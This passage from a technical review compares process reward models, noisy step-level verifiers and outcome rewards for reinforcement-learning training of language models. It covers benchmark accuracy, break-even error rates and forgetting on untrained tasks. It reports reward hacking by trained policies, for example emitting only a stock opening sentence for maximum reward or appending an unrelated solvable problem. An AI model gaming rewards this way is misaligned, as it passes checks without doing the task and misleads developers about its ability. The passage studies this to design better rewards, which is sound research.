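Jia and colleagues also trained a PRM without step labels. It learned to predict whether the final answer was wrong, giving the most weight to the point in the solution that looked most likely to contain a mistake. This PRM averaged 40.2, ahead of the five other methods they trained on the same model but far below the 73.5 of the best PRM in the table. Some solutions reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so the final answer is a noisy label for the steps.

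A PRM's weakness can show even when it only chooses among finished answers, which puts much less pressure on it than training does. Xie and colleagues had PRMs pick the best of eight answers from a 14-billion-parameter model. The model's single most likely answer was right 72.7% of the time on average, and a majority vote among the eight answers was right 75.8% of the time. The best PRM reached 76.1%. The PRM trained on uncorrected continuation labels reached 71.5%, which was worse than using the model's most likely answer without a PRM.

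### Accuracy before training is not accuracy during training

ProcessBench contains solutions that models generated to solve the problem, so a weakness in a PRM that affects one solution in a thousand hardly changes the PRM's benchmark score. A policy trained against that PRM may learn to trigger the weakness every time.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the best PRM in the ProcessBench table, as the only reward. The PRM failed within 100 updates. Its reward rose to the maximum of 1.0 while accuracy fell to 0%, because the model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The PRM checks for the first wrong step, and this sentence contains no errors.

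The same experiment with a smaller PRM, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, led to long answers that looked like mathematics. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what the PRM was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained model answer new problems from AIME 2025, then reworded its answers without changing the mathematics:

| Answers | Average PRM reward |
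|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.246 |
| Model after training | 0.641 |
| The trained model's answers, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had added 0.395 to the reward, and rewording removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain, so this part apparently depended on style. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the other 57% to content, but the content was not necessarily correct, since the model still failed nearly all the problems it trained on.

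In a separate static test before training, rewording ordinary solutions lowered the scores from two PRMs by only 0.01 and 0.02 on average. This fits the idea that training exposed a sensitivity to style that the static test did not detect. But PRM size may also explain the difference, because the static test used PRMs with 7 billion parameters and the 43% comes from one with 1.5 billion. A better control would have reworded the untrained model's answers and scored them with the same small PRM. Without it, some of the 0.169 could be an ordinary effect of rewording on that PRM.

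The training test was also unusually harsh. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and a model this small almost never solves one, so there were few good solutions for any reward to reinforce. The test shows that a PRM can score well on a benchmark and still be unsafe as a reward, but not how quickly the same PRM would fail with a stronger policy and easier problems.

Other experiments found the same divergence under less extreme conditions. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), an agent's success rate began to fall after 400 training steps, dropping from 82% to 70%, while the reward from its PRM kept rising. The researchers trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping they wouldn't share weaknesses, but the rewards from all of them kept rising too.

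How a policy exploits a PRM also depends on how the PRM was trained. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a policy rewarded only by a supervised PRM collapsed around iteration 30 into empty or very short replies. With a second PRM, trained without step labels, the exploitation began much later. The policy also exploited a third PRM, a supervised one that used the second PRM's verdicts as labels, but by writing the whole solution as one long step, much as in one of Cheng and colleagues' runs.

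In *ScalePRM* (2025), the reward models reasoned about a solution before judging it. The policy learned to attempt the given problem and then append an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the reward models gave the whole response full marks. With judges that checked the solution's steps, rewards reached the maximum within 50 to 100 training steps. With a judge that checked the final outcome, training went smoothly until step 400 and then collapsed. The researchers prevented this by requiring exactly one final answer and allowing nothing after it.

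### Updating the PRM as the policy changes

If the PRM becomes inaccurate because the policy changes, one remedy is to keep training it on the policy's latest attempts. New step labels for every batch would be too expensive, so Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, developed a method called PRIME that needs only the final result. The PRM is itself a language model, and it gives each word $y_t$ the reward

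$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the PRM, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $\beta$ sets the scale. A word's reward is $0.69\beta$ if the PRM assigns it twice the probability that the reference model does, and $-0.69\beta$ if the PRM assigns it half.

After each batch, a checker marks the final answers as right or wrong, and PRIME adjusts the PRM so that an answer's total reward better predicts its mark. Suppose the policy starts writing "Thus, clearly" because the phrase raises its step rewards without making its answers more accurate. The next batch will contain wrong answers with high total rewards, and the PRM will learn to score the phrase lower, whereas a fixed PRM would keep rewarding it.

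Cui and colleagues found that updating the process reward model during training was key to their method's success. They argue that a policy trained against any fixed reward model will eventually exploit it, because the policy's answers become less like those the reward model was trained on.

Updating the PRM corrects the total reward for an answer but may not correct the rewards for individual steps. If the total for a two-word answer should be 2, rewards of 1 and 1 fit as well as rewards of 3 and −1. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) identifies this as a possible mismatch, since the PRM learns from complete answers but has to score incomplete ones. The ProcessBench results give some reason for concern, because EurusPRM-Stage2, which Xie and colleagues credit to Cui's group, averaged only 31.3.

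Yet PRIME did better than outcome-only training, which suggests that a PRM can be useful without being very good at locating mistakes. PRIME also rewarded the policy for the verified final answer, a protection that many of the failed experiments lacked.

### Process rewards against outcome rewards

Yuan and colleagues provide the clearest comparison, because they tested exact solvers and sampled continuations on the same games. All figures are shares of puzzles or games that the trained model completed successfully:

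| Version and task | Exact solver | Sampled continuations | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, Sudoku | 56.3% | 34.7% | 48.4% |
| First version, Minesweeper | 10.4% | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| Later version, Sudoku | 80.6% | 0.0% | 29.0% |

Exact solvers beat outcome rewards in all three comparisons, and sampled continuations lost in all three. The worst failure was in the later version, where the continuation method, VinePPO, used only three continuations per estimate. If the chance of success is again 5% before a good move and 6% after it, all six continuations (three before the move and three after) fail 71% of the time, and the move then gets no credit.

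Tic-Tac-Toe was an exception. In the first version, the model trained on sampled continuations had a return of −0.11 as first player, compared with −0.18 for outcome-only training. As second player the two were nearly equal, at −0.20 and −0.21. A game of Tic-Tac-Toe lasts at most nine moves and a weak player often gets a draw or a win, so 100 continuations give much more information about a position than they do in Sudoku. This supports the view that sampling noise was a large part of the problem in the harder games.

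In the first version, exact solvers and outcome rewards used fairly similar amounts of computing. Both methods had 100 updates with 128 attempts each, and the Sudoku solver itself added a negligible amount. The exact solver's 7.8-point lead in Sudoku is therefore good evidence that reliable step feedback helped, although each method had only one training run. Sampled continuations did worse than outcome rewards even though they used far more computing, with 100 extra playthroughs for every position.

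The later version's lead of 51.6 points is harder to interpret. For each update, the solver method started 64 puzzles and sampled four moves per position, while the outcome method started 32 puzzles and played each one eight times. Both methods therefore sampled 256 replies per turn while every game continued, but games ended at different times and the researchers didn't match the total number of replies. The solver also steered each game towards better positions, so the lead reflects both better rewards and training on better positions.

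The lead was much smaller outside the games. On the seven general benchmarks in the first version, the models trained with exact solvers or the 10,000-simulation search averaged about one point higher than the outcome-only models. Models trained on sampled continuations were within 0.2 points of the outcome-only ones. Each model was trained only once, so even the one-point lead is weak evidence.

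In mathematics, the results depend heavily on the PRM and on how training uses it. Cui and colleagues report that PRIME improved performance by 6.9% over outcome-only training and needed 2.5 times fewer samples to reach the same level. The saving in computing must be smaller, because PRIME also has to run and update a second language model, which a simple answer checker doesn't require.

*ScalePRM* also reports that, with the format rules in place, training with a judge that checked the steps produced a better policy than training with verified final answers on every benchmark in the comparison. But the judge gave one reward for the whole response, so the result supports checking the reasoning as well as the answer and is weaker evidence for giving each step a separate reward.

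*rePIRL* (2026) shows that a learned process reward can work without any reward for the final answer. Its PRM learns from expert solutions, and training on its scores alone improved Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by 13.6% on MATH-500. That figure compares the trained model with the base model, so it doesn't show whether outcome rewards would have done better. The lack of an outcome-reward control matters because even random rewards can raise a Qwen model's score on this benchmark.

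In Gao's experiment, by contrast, summing the step scores caused a collapse. Cheng and colleagues got the same result until they changed how training combined the scores. PRMs can beat outcome rewards in mathematics, but the successful runs used safeguards such as continual updates, verified answers or strict format rules. Using a fixed PRM as the only reward is much riskier.

### An expert with three suggestions

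On the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, Yuan and colleagues used the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash as the expert. Whenever the policy reached a new point in a conversation, the expert independently suggested three actions. The policy's action earned 1 if it matched any of them, 0 if it was valid but matched none, and −1 if it was invalid.

The main weakness is that three suggestions can't cover every good action. Suppose an assistant could sensibly take any of four actions next, and the expert is equally likely to suggest each. All three suggestions will miss a particular good action 42% of the time. If the expert suggests a good action only 5% of the time, all three suggestions will miss it 86% of the time. The policy then gets the same reward for that action as for a valid but useless one.

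These false negatives push the policy towards the expert's habits, which needn't hurt if the habits are good. False positives are more dangerous. To limit them, the researchers let the expert see the customer's hidden situation, the marking criteria and a reference solution. They also tested the expert four times on each training task and kept only the tasks it solved every time, which left 27 airline tasks and 61 retail tasks. The expert was therefore more reliable in training than it would be on a random task. But an expert that can solve a task from the start may still give bad advice in the middle of a conversation that the policy has already mishandled.

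The method of matching actions can also cause errors. A program compared tool calls with the expert's and required an exact match after standardising their format. A language model, which makes mistakes of its own, judged whether two messages to the customer meant the same thing.

The resulting policy outperformed outcome-only training on held-out airline and retail tasks, the most encouraging 2026 result for an imperfect oracle in agent training. But the two policies didn't have equal compute or information. Although both trained for 100 updates with eight starting tasks each, one also received three suggestions from a stronger model at every point it reached, which drew on hidden information. The two runs also normalised their rewards differently.

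Part of the gain may therefore come from learning what a better model would do, which doesn't require reinforcement learning. The researchers could test this by training a third policy only to imitate the expert's successful conversations. If it did equally well, the advantage would come from access to the expert rather than from rewarding each step.

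## How reliable must step feedback be to be worth having?

On a long task, a policy that nearly always fails learns very little from outcome rewards, so even a poor oracle can give it a stronger signal if the oracle's errors are random. Systematic errors do more harm on longer tasks, because each extra step is another chance for the policy to repeat a mistake it learned from the oracle.

### The break-even point

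Yuan and colleagues use a toy task of $T$ steps, each correct with probability $p$. The average learning signal is $Tp(1-p)$ with perfect step feedback and $Tp^T(1-p)$ with an outcome reward. Their task has no oracle errors, so the calculations below extend it and don't appear in their paper.

Random errors multiply the average gradient by *J*. The two signals are then equally large when

$$J\,T\,p(1-p) = T\,p^{T}(1-p) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad J = p^{T-1}$$

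If the policy gets 90% of its steps right, the break-even *J* is 0.81 for a task of 3 steps, 0.39 for 10 steps and 0.006 for 50. With 50 steps, the oracle could flip 49.7% of its verdicts at random and still match the outcome reward.

The policy succeeds at the whole task with probability $p^T$, so the break-even *J* is its success rate divided by $p$. As a rough rule, *J* should be higher than the policy's success rate. In the first version of the Tsinghua experiments, the base model solved 3.9% of the 40-step Sudokus, so its break-even *J* is about 0.04. The model trained on outcome rewards solved 48.4%, so its break-even is about 0.49. An oracle can therefore be worth having early in training but not later, even if its error rates don't change.

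Step rewards from sampled continuations did worse than outcome rewards on those same Sudokus. These step rewards weren't yes-or-no verdicts, so *J* doesn't strictly apply to them, but the result suggests that noisy step rewards aren't always worthwhile, even on a long task.

### Counting the noise as well

The formula compares only the average size of the updates. A developer can make up for small updates by raising the learning rate, and GRPO partly makes up for them by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Neither removes the noise from learning on a limited sample of attempts. A fairer comparison is how many attempts each kind of feedback needs to produce an equally clear signal.

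To calculate this in the toy task, give each step its own parameter, subtract the average reward, and divide the squared mean of each update by its variance. With $p = 0.9$ and an oracle that flips verdicts at random, the break-even is much higher:

| Steps | Break-even *J*, average signal only | Break-even *J*, noise included | Flips allowed, noise included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 2% |
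| 10 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 11% |
| 50 | 0.006 | 0.12 | 44% |

Longer tasks still tolerate more random error, but a ten-step task tolerates about a third as many flips as the simple formula implies, and a three-step task tolerates almost none.

Partial credit changes the break-even point even more. Suppose the outcome reward is the number of right steps, rather than a single mark for a perfect attempt. The average signal for each step is then $p(1-p)$, the same as a perfect step oracle would give, so the break-even *J* in the simple formula is 1 for a task of any length. Two fifty-step tasks can therefore have break-even points of 0.006 and 1 solely because their results are scored differently. Step feedback can still be less noisy than the total number of right steps, because the total also varies with all the other steps.

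### A strong signal in the wrong direction

An oracle can exceed all of these break-even points and still do harm if its errors are systematic. The earlier oracle that reverses every verdict in 10% of states still has an overall *J* of 0.8. On a fifty-step task, a policy that gets 95% of its steps right succeeds 7.7% of the time, so the oracle's *J* is about ten times the simple break-even of 0.08. But if the policy learns a separate choice for each state, it learns the wrong one in that 10% of states, sooner if the signal is larger, and its success rate falls to $0.9^{50}$, or 0.5%.

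Under the same assumption, the policy can reach 90% success on a three-step task only if the oracle reverses its verdicts in at most one state in 29. On a fifty-step task, the limit is one in 475. Longer tasks therefore allow a smaller share of reversed states, while the opposite holds for the other kind of error.

The Tic-Tac-Toe experiment can't give a minimum *J* for useful feedback, because the search budget doesn't distinguish the two kinds of error. The model makes at most five moves in a game, so even if the errors were random, a fairly low error rate would have been enough for outcome rewards to do better than step feedback. But random errors wouldn't explain why the trained model did worse than the base model.

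### Can totals replace step rewards?

A theorem in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* seems to contradict the toy task, where the outcome signal shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. The theorem shows that, under a standard assumption about the data, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps.

In the proof, the learner reconstructs the step rewards from a fixed collection of past attempts, each labeled only with its total reward. It looks for the reward function whose step rewards add up most closely to those totals, much as a shopper could work out item prices from enough receipts that showed only totals. It then labels the steps of other attempts with the reconstructed rewards and trains on those attempts with any method designed for step rewards.

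This works only if the old attempts cover the situations that the new policy will meet. The theorem measures coverage with the state-action concentrability coefficient:

$$C = \max_{h,\,s,\,a}\; \frac{d^{\pi}(s_h,a_h)}{d^{\text{off}}(s_h,a_h)}$$

The numerator is how often the new policy reaches state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$, and the denominator is how often the old data do the same. If the new policy makes a certain move in 10% of its games and the old data contain it in 2%, the ratio is 5. The coefficient is the largest such ratio. If the new policy makes a move that never appears in the old data, the coefficient is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

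With $H$ steps, $N$ past attempts and a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, the error in estimating a policy's average reward is, up to a constant, at most

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. To keep this bound fixed, the number of attempts has to grow with $H^3$ and with $C$. Going from 10 steps to 50 multiplies it by 125 even if $C$ stays the same.

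$C$ is an important advance because it compares single steps rather than whole attempts. Earlier approaches could require the old data to contain every complete sequence the new policy might produce, which can take exponentially more data. This matters in Sudoku because a player can reach the same grid by filling the same cells in many orders, so different attempts can provide evidence about the same grid.

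In written reasoning, though, the state is all the text so far, so two solutions that have diverged never return to the same state. At the last step, the coefficient therefore compares whole solutions. Suppose the old policy gets each of 50 steps right 90% of the time and the new one always writes the same correct solution. If each step has only one right continuation, $C$ is at least $1/0.9^{50}$, or 194, which is one divided by the old policy's success rate. The coverage assumption therefore contains the same exponential factor as the toy task.

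The theorem also compares a total reward with the step rewards that add up to it, whereas the toy task compares an outcome with an oracle that has information the outcome doesn't reveal. If a Sudoku gives a reward of 1 for a complete solution and nothing before that, its true step rewards are zero until the final result, so revealing them separately adds nothing. But the Sudoku oracle has the solution and can mark the seventh digit right or wrong, so the theorem doesn't show that such an oracle is unnecessary.

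It assumes error-free rewards, so it doesn't give a minimum reliability either. It does show that sparse feedback can contain much more information than a training method extracts from it. GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same credit and doesn't reconstruct step rewards, so some of its weakness on long tasks may come from the algorithm rather than from the sparse feedback. The paper suggests that the algorithm is the likely cause of any gap in practice between sparse and step-by-step feedback.

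The equivalence has limits even in theory. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies learners that gather their own data, gives an efficient algorithm for learning from totals under a related coverage condition. But it also proves that the gap between outcome feedback and step feedback can be exponential.

### Paying for progress

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* also proves that when the learner can run continuations or call a verifier, the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward. A step's advantage is the change it makes to that policy's chance of success. Rewarding the chance of success itself instead can lead to a worse policy.

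A made-up choice between two routes shows the difference. The reference policy picks a route at random and has a 70% chance of success before it chooses:

| | Chance after step 1 | Chance after step 2 | Sum of chances | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | +0.2 |
| Route B, with the right second move | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | +0.3 |

Route B is better for a policy that makes the right second move, but the reference policy makes that move only half the time. Adding up the estimated chance of success at each step favours route A, because its early chances are higher. If we instead add up the changes in that chance from step to step, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final chance minus the starting 0.7, and route B comes out ahead. Potential-based rewards cancel in the same way.

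It works only if training also credits the first step with the later change. If training credits each step only with its own change, the first step of route B gets −0.2 and the policy learns to take route A. Route A still beats the reference policy's 70%, but it isn't the best strategy.

In 2024, Setlur and colleagues turned the idea into a training method in *Rewarding Progress*. Their process advantage verifiers are models that predict how much a step changes the chance that a separate policy, called the prover, will succeed. They claimed that reinforcement learning with these rewards was up to six times as sample-efficient as with outcome rewards.

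The choice of prover matters because the prover has to distinguish good steps from bad ones. A prover that recovers from every mistake barely penalizes bad steps, and one that fails from every position barely rewards good ones. Even perfectly accurate estimates of either prover's chances of success would give the policy almost nothing to learn from.

### Judges at 81% and 92%

The closest thing to a measured threshold comes from judges of final answers. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurately language models judge answers against a reference answer, then used some of those models' judgments as the reward for training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, judges with accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse than before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it.

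The benchmark contains 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, so accuracy converts directly into *J*, as twice the accuracy minus 1:

| Judge | Accuracy | *J* on the benchmark | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 60.95% | 0.22 | Worse than before |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.10% | 0.62 | Worse than before |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.00% | 0.84 | Better |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.80% | 0.90 | Better |

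A judge with a *J* of 0.62 shouldn't have done harm if its errors were random. Rad and colleagues' programming model improved with a *J* of only 0.3, which would be 65% accuracy on a balanced benchmark like this one. So either the judge did worse on the policy's own answers than on the benchmark, or its errors followed a pattern that training made worse. Both explanations are plausible. Yan and colleagues found that judges often rejected right answers that listed several values in a different order or left an expression unsimplified. These errors are systematic, but they are false negatives, so they don't show whether the policy also learned to trigger false positives.

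These results can't locate a threshold even for this one policy, because there are only four judges and the gap between 81% and 92% is too wide. The judges also differed in size and family, so accuracy wasn't the only thing that changed.

The judges' heavy reliance on the reference answer is the more worrying finding for step feedback. Without it, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 74.4%, below the 81.1% of the judge that made the policy worse. A judge of intermediate steps usually has no reference for the next step, so a model that judges final answers with 81% accuracy may be much less accurate at judging steps.

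### Why accuracy isn't enough

Even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy poorly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks in the right order, regardless of how far apart the scores are. A reward model that scores three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 can rank them perfectly, but a policy that trains on the raw scores has little to learn from such small differences.

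Reward variance, the variance of the scores across the policy's own answers to a question, measures this separation. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is provably at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long, however accurate the reward model is.

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with different reward models. A separate, high-quality reward model stood in for human preferences and defined the true reward. They also built a perfectly accurate reward with low variance by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order:

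| Reward used for training | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on existing answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained only on the policy's own answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Model trained half on each kind of answer | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Model trained only on existing answers | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |
| True reward, squeezed together | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

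The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect models did better than the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy.

Those correlations cover only six reward models, one of which was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy hurts. Razin and colleagues also found that the advantage of the imperfect models was temporary: with longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall as the policy exploited the reward models' mistakes. Unlike GRPO, the method used in the main experiments doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Doing so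 would undo much of the effect of squeezing the scores together, but it would also magnify any noise in them.

When an oracle's verdicts are only 1 or 0, their variance can be low simply because the policy is nearly always right. Suppose a perfect Sudoku oracle judges a policy that gets 99% of its fills right. In about 92% of groups of eight moves, all the verdicts are 1, so the policy learns nothing from them. A weaker policy could learn plenty from the same oracle. This matches another of their results, that the best reward model for one policy can be a poor one for a different policy.

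A single accuracy threshold would therefore be misleading even if someone measured it precisely. It would also be misleading because, in the table, the reward model that did best of the three on existing answers did worst on the answers the policy wrote, so a benchmark of existing answers would have ranked these models in the wrong order.

### Fewer labels or noisier labels

A developer with a limited budget may have to choose between checking a few steps carefully and checking all of them less reliably. In the toy task, checking a random fifth of the steps perfectly gives the same average signal as judging every step and flipping 40% of the verdicts. With $p = 0.9$, checking fewer steps perfectly takes only a little over half as many attempts to produce an equally clear signal, because the unchecked steps add no noise. Perfect checks also can't teach the policy a systematic mistake.

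Gokul and Meher (2026), in *ORION*, made a similar comparison in supervised learning. They trained small Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to work out the result of a series of paper folds. An extra training signal taught the network the exact state of the sheet after each fold. They then removed or corrupted some of those labels and tested the network on problems outside the range it had trained on:

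| Labels for the intermediate states | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Every step | 9.9% |
| A quarter of the steps | 10.1% |
| One step per problem | 10.1% |
| None | 9.5% |
| 5% corrupted | 8.8% |
| 10% corrupted | 9.3% |
| 25% corrupted | 8.6% |

One correct label per problem worked as well as labelling every step, and all three networks with corrupted labels did worse than the network with no labels. We would expect this if the reliability of the labels mattered more than how many steps were labelled.

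But the differences are tiny, and each result comes from a single training run, which Gokul and Meher call exploratory. If the test had 1,000 problems, as some of their others did, a score near 10% would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, so chance could explain the whole pattern. Even correct labels added at most 0.6 points here, so corrupting them could remove little benefit. The experiment also can't test for exploitable errors, because a supervised network's behavior doesn't affect which labels it receives.

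## Why would the damage reach tasks the model never trained on?

The weak-oracle model that Yuan and colleagues trained scored below the base model on seven unrelated benchmarks. It is not obvious why learning bad Tic-Tac-Toe from a weak search would make a model worse at competition mathematics. Several mechanisms could cause the drop, and most of the evidence about them comes from training on final answers rather than steps.

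### What a lower score can mean

Sometimes noisy step rewards only shrink the improvement on an untrained task, without making the model worse than it was before training. Yuan and colleagues also tested their Sudoku models on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Training with the exact solver raised the WebShop score from 27.4 to 34.3, while training with noisy sampled continuations raised it only to 30.2, a gain about 60% smaller.

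Losing a skill is different because the trained model can no longer solve a problem that the base model could. Average accuracy can hide this loss. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models trained on their own majority answers lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it on only 0.7%, while single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose. Accuracy can stay flat or rise despite such losses if a model becomes more reliable on problems it already solved some of the time.

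A model can also keep a skill but pick up a habit that stops it from using the skill. It might answer before it finishes reasoning, or write its answer in a form the grader can't read.

| Explanation | Score | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer never arose | At or above the base model | A copy trained with correct rewards scores higher |
| Skill was lost | Below the base model | The score stays low with many attempts, a fixed answer format and enforced long reasoning |
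| Harmful habit carried over | Below the base model | The score recovers when the format or the length of reasoning is fixed |

### Random noise and a 30-point fall

The largest reported fall on other tasks comes from Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO and tested it on other subjects. By default, their noisy checker randomly accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of right ones, which gives a *J* of 0.7.

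| Test | Base model | Clean rewards | Noisy rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 73.9 | 73.9 | 43.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 55.0 | 55.9 | 33.9 |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 60.7 | 61.1 | 50.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 28.4 | 29.1 | 19.4 |

The model trained on mathematics with clean rewards stayed at or slightly above its starting level, while the one trained with noisy rewards fell far below it, so training on mathematics alone didn't cause the damage. The noisy model scored 19.4% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would score about 25%. This suggests that some of its replies contained no choice the grader could count. If so, at least part of the drop came from failing to give a usable answer rather than from losing scientific knowledge, although the accuracies alone can't confirm this.

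The size of the fall is also surprising, because with a *J* of 0.7 the theory of random errors predicts only slower learning. A likely reason is that GRPO takes a large step towards a wrong answer that happens to earn a rare reward, as suggested for Zhu and Kang's random labels. With this checker, a group of eight wrong answers has a 57% chance of containing at least one such reward. Before training, this Llama model was correct in only 12.6% of its attempts on six mathematics benchmarks. If the training problems were equally hard, nearly half of all rewards would have gone to wrong answers.

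Two other runs support this explanation. Cai and colleagues trained two models with corrections for the noise and without dividing by each group's standard deviation, the step that magnifies rare rewards. Those models scored 73.8 and 74.2 on ARC-Challenge. Because both models had both changes, the comparison can't separate their effects.

### Wrong labels the model would have written anyway

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems, with between 10% and 90% of the correct answers replaced. In one set of runs, the replacement was text the model was unlikely to produce, so almost no attempt could match it. In the other, it was a wrong answer the model had just generated. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks and on three other benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, GPQA-Diamond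 and MMLU-Pro). Before training, the model scored 24.8 on mathematics and 27.7 on the others.

| Labels replaced | Unlikely text: maths | Unlikely text: other | Own wrong answers: maths | Own wrong answers: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 60.9 | 38.2 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 58.0 | 37.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 57.2 | 35.5 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 54.7 | 35.0 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 51.8 | 21.7 | 25.8 |

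The model's own wrong answers did more harm as labels, as expected, because the update can reinforce them. As the share of these labels rose from 10% to 70%, the mathematics average fell by 3.2 points and the average on other subjects fell by 10.1, so checking only mathematics would have missed most of the damage.

But nearly all of that damage is improvement that failed to carry over to other tasks. Every model in the table stayed well above the base model except the one trained on labels that were 90% its own wrong answers, which fell 3.1 points below the base model on mathematics and 1.9 points below it on the other tests.

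Format probably explains much of the transfer, too. The base model scored 14.1% on GPQA-Diamond, again far below random guessing. Its ARC-Challenge score rose from 35.8% to 84.6% after training with 10% of its own wrong answers as labels. The 800 mathematics problems can't have taught it that much school science, so it more likely learned to finish its answers in a readable form.

This makes the averages on other subjects unreliable. Yang and colleagues also tried several standard remedies with half the labels replaced by the model's own wrong answers. Plain training and three of these remedies ended with mathematics averages between 34.8 and 36.6, but their averages on other subjects ranged from 35.5 to 56.2, and their ARC-Challenge scores ranged from 45.6% to 82.9%. A difference of several points on other subjects between two single runs is therefore weak evidence about the effect of noise.

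### Updates to shared weights

A language model uses the same parameters for Tic-Tac-Toe and for algebra, so an update for one changes the other. This can be helpful. When Yang and colleagues trained a model with half the labels wrong, its most common answer became more accurate even on the mislabelled problems. Early in training, it improved about as fast on those as on the correctly labelled ones. They attribute this to the shared parameters, which let what the model learned from the correct labels carry over to the mislabelled problems.

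A standard approximation shows when the effect on another task turns harmful. Let $S_B$ be the model's score on task B, and let each update move the parameters by $\eta u$, where $u$ has the average $\hat g$. The expected change in the score is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta S_B] \approx \eta\,\nabla S_B\cdot \hat g \;+\; \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(H_B\,\mathbb{E}[uu^\top]\right)$$

The first term is positive if the average update points in a direction that also helps task B. The second term depends on $H_B$, the curvature of the score on task B. If earlier training has tuned the model well for task B, moving the parameters in almost any direction lowers that score, so the second term is negative, and noisier updates make it more negative.

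Random errors multiply $\hat g$ by *J*, which shrinks the first term without changing its sign, so they reduce useful transfer but can't turn it into harm. They can damage an existing skill only through the second term. A systematic error adds its own direction to $\hat g$, and if that direction hurts task B, the harm builds up with every update.

This suggests an experiment that takes little compute. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of updates leaves the total of the first term unchanged but halves the total of the second. If the weak Tic-Tac-Toe search caused the damage by pushing the model in a consistently bad direction, scores on other benchmarks should fall about as much as before. If accumulated noise in the updates caused it, scores should fall about half as much. The original runs were short and used a low learning rate, which makes a consistently bad direction somewhat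 more likely to be the cause.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) measures how much training degrades circuits, the groups of internal components that carry out particular computations. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to answer science questions, supervised fine-tuning on example answers disrupted more of the circuits and caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Measuring the Tic-Tac-Toe models in the same way would help test whether circuit damage explains the weak-oracle model's lower scores. If its circuits for mathematics were as intact as those of the model trained with 10,000 simulations, damage to those circuits would be a poor explanation.

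### Drift from the base model

A simpler possibility is that a model forgets in proportion to how far training moves it, and the content of the wrong verdicts hardly matters. Shenfeld and colleagues argue for a version of this in *RL's Razor* (2025). They found that the KL divergence between the trained model and the base model, measured on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets of other tasks. In a small network trained on images of digits, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning caused about the same forgetting at the same divergence. Reinforcement learning usually caused less forgetting because, among the many solutions to the new task, it tended to find one close to the base model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the fit as $R^2 = 0.96$, so distance would account for almost all the variation in forgetting.

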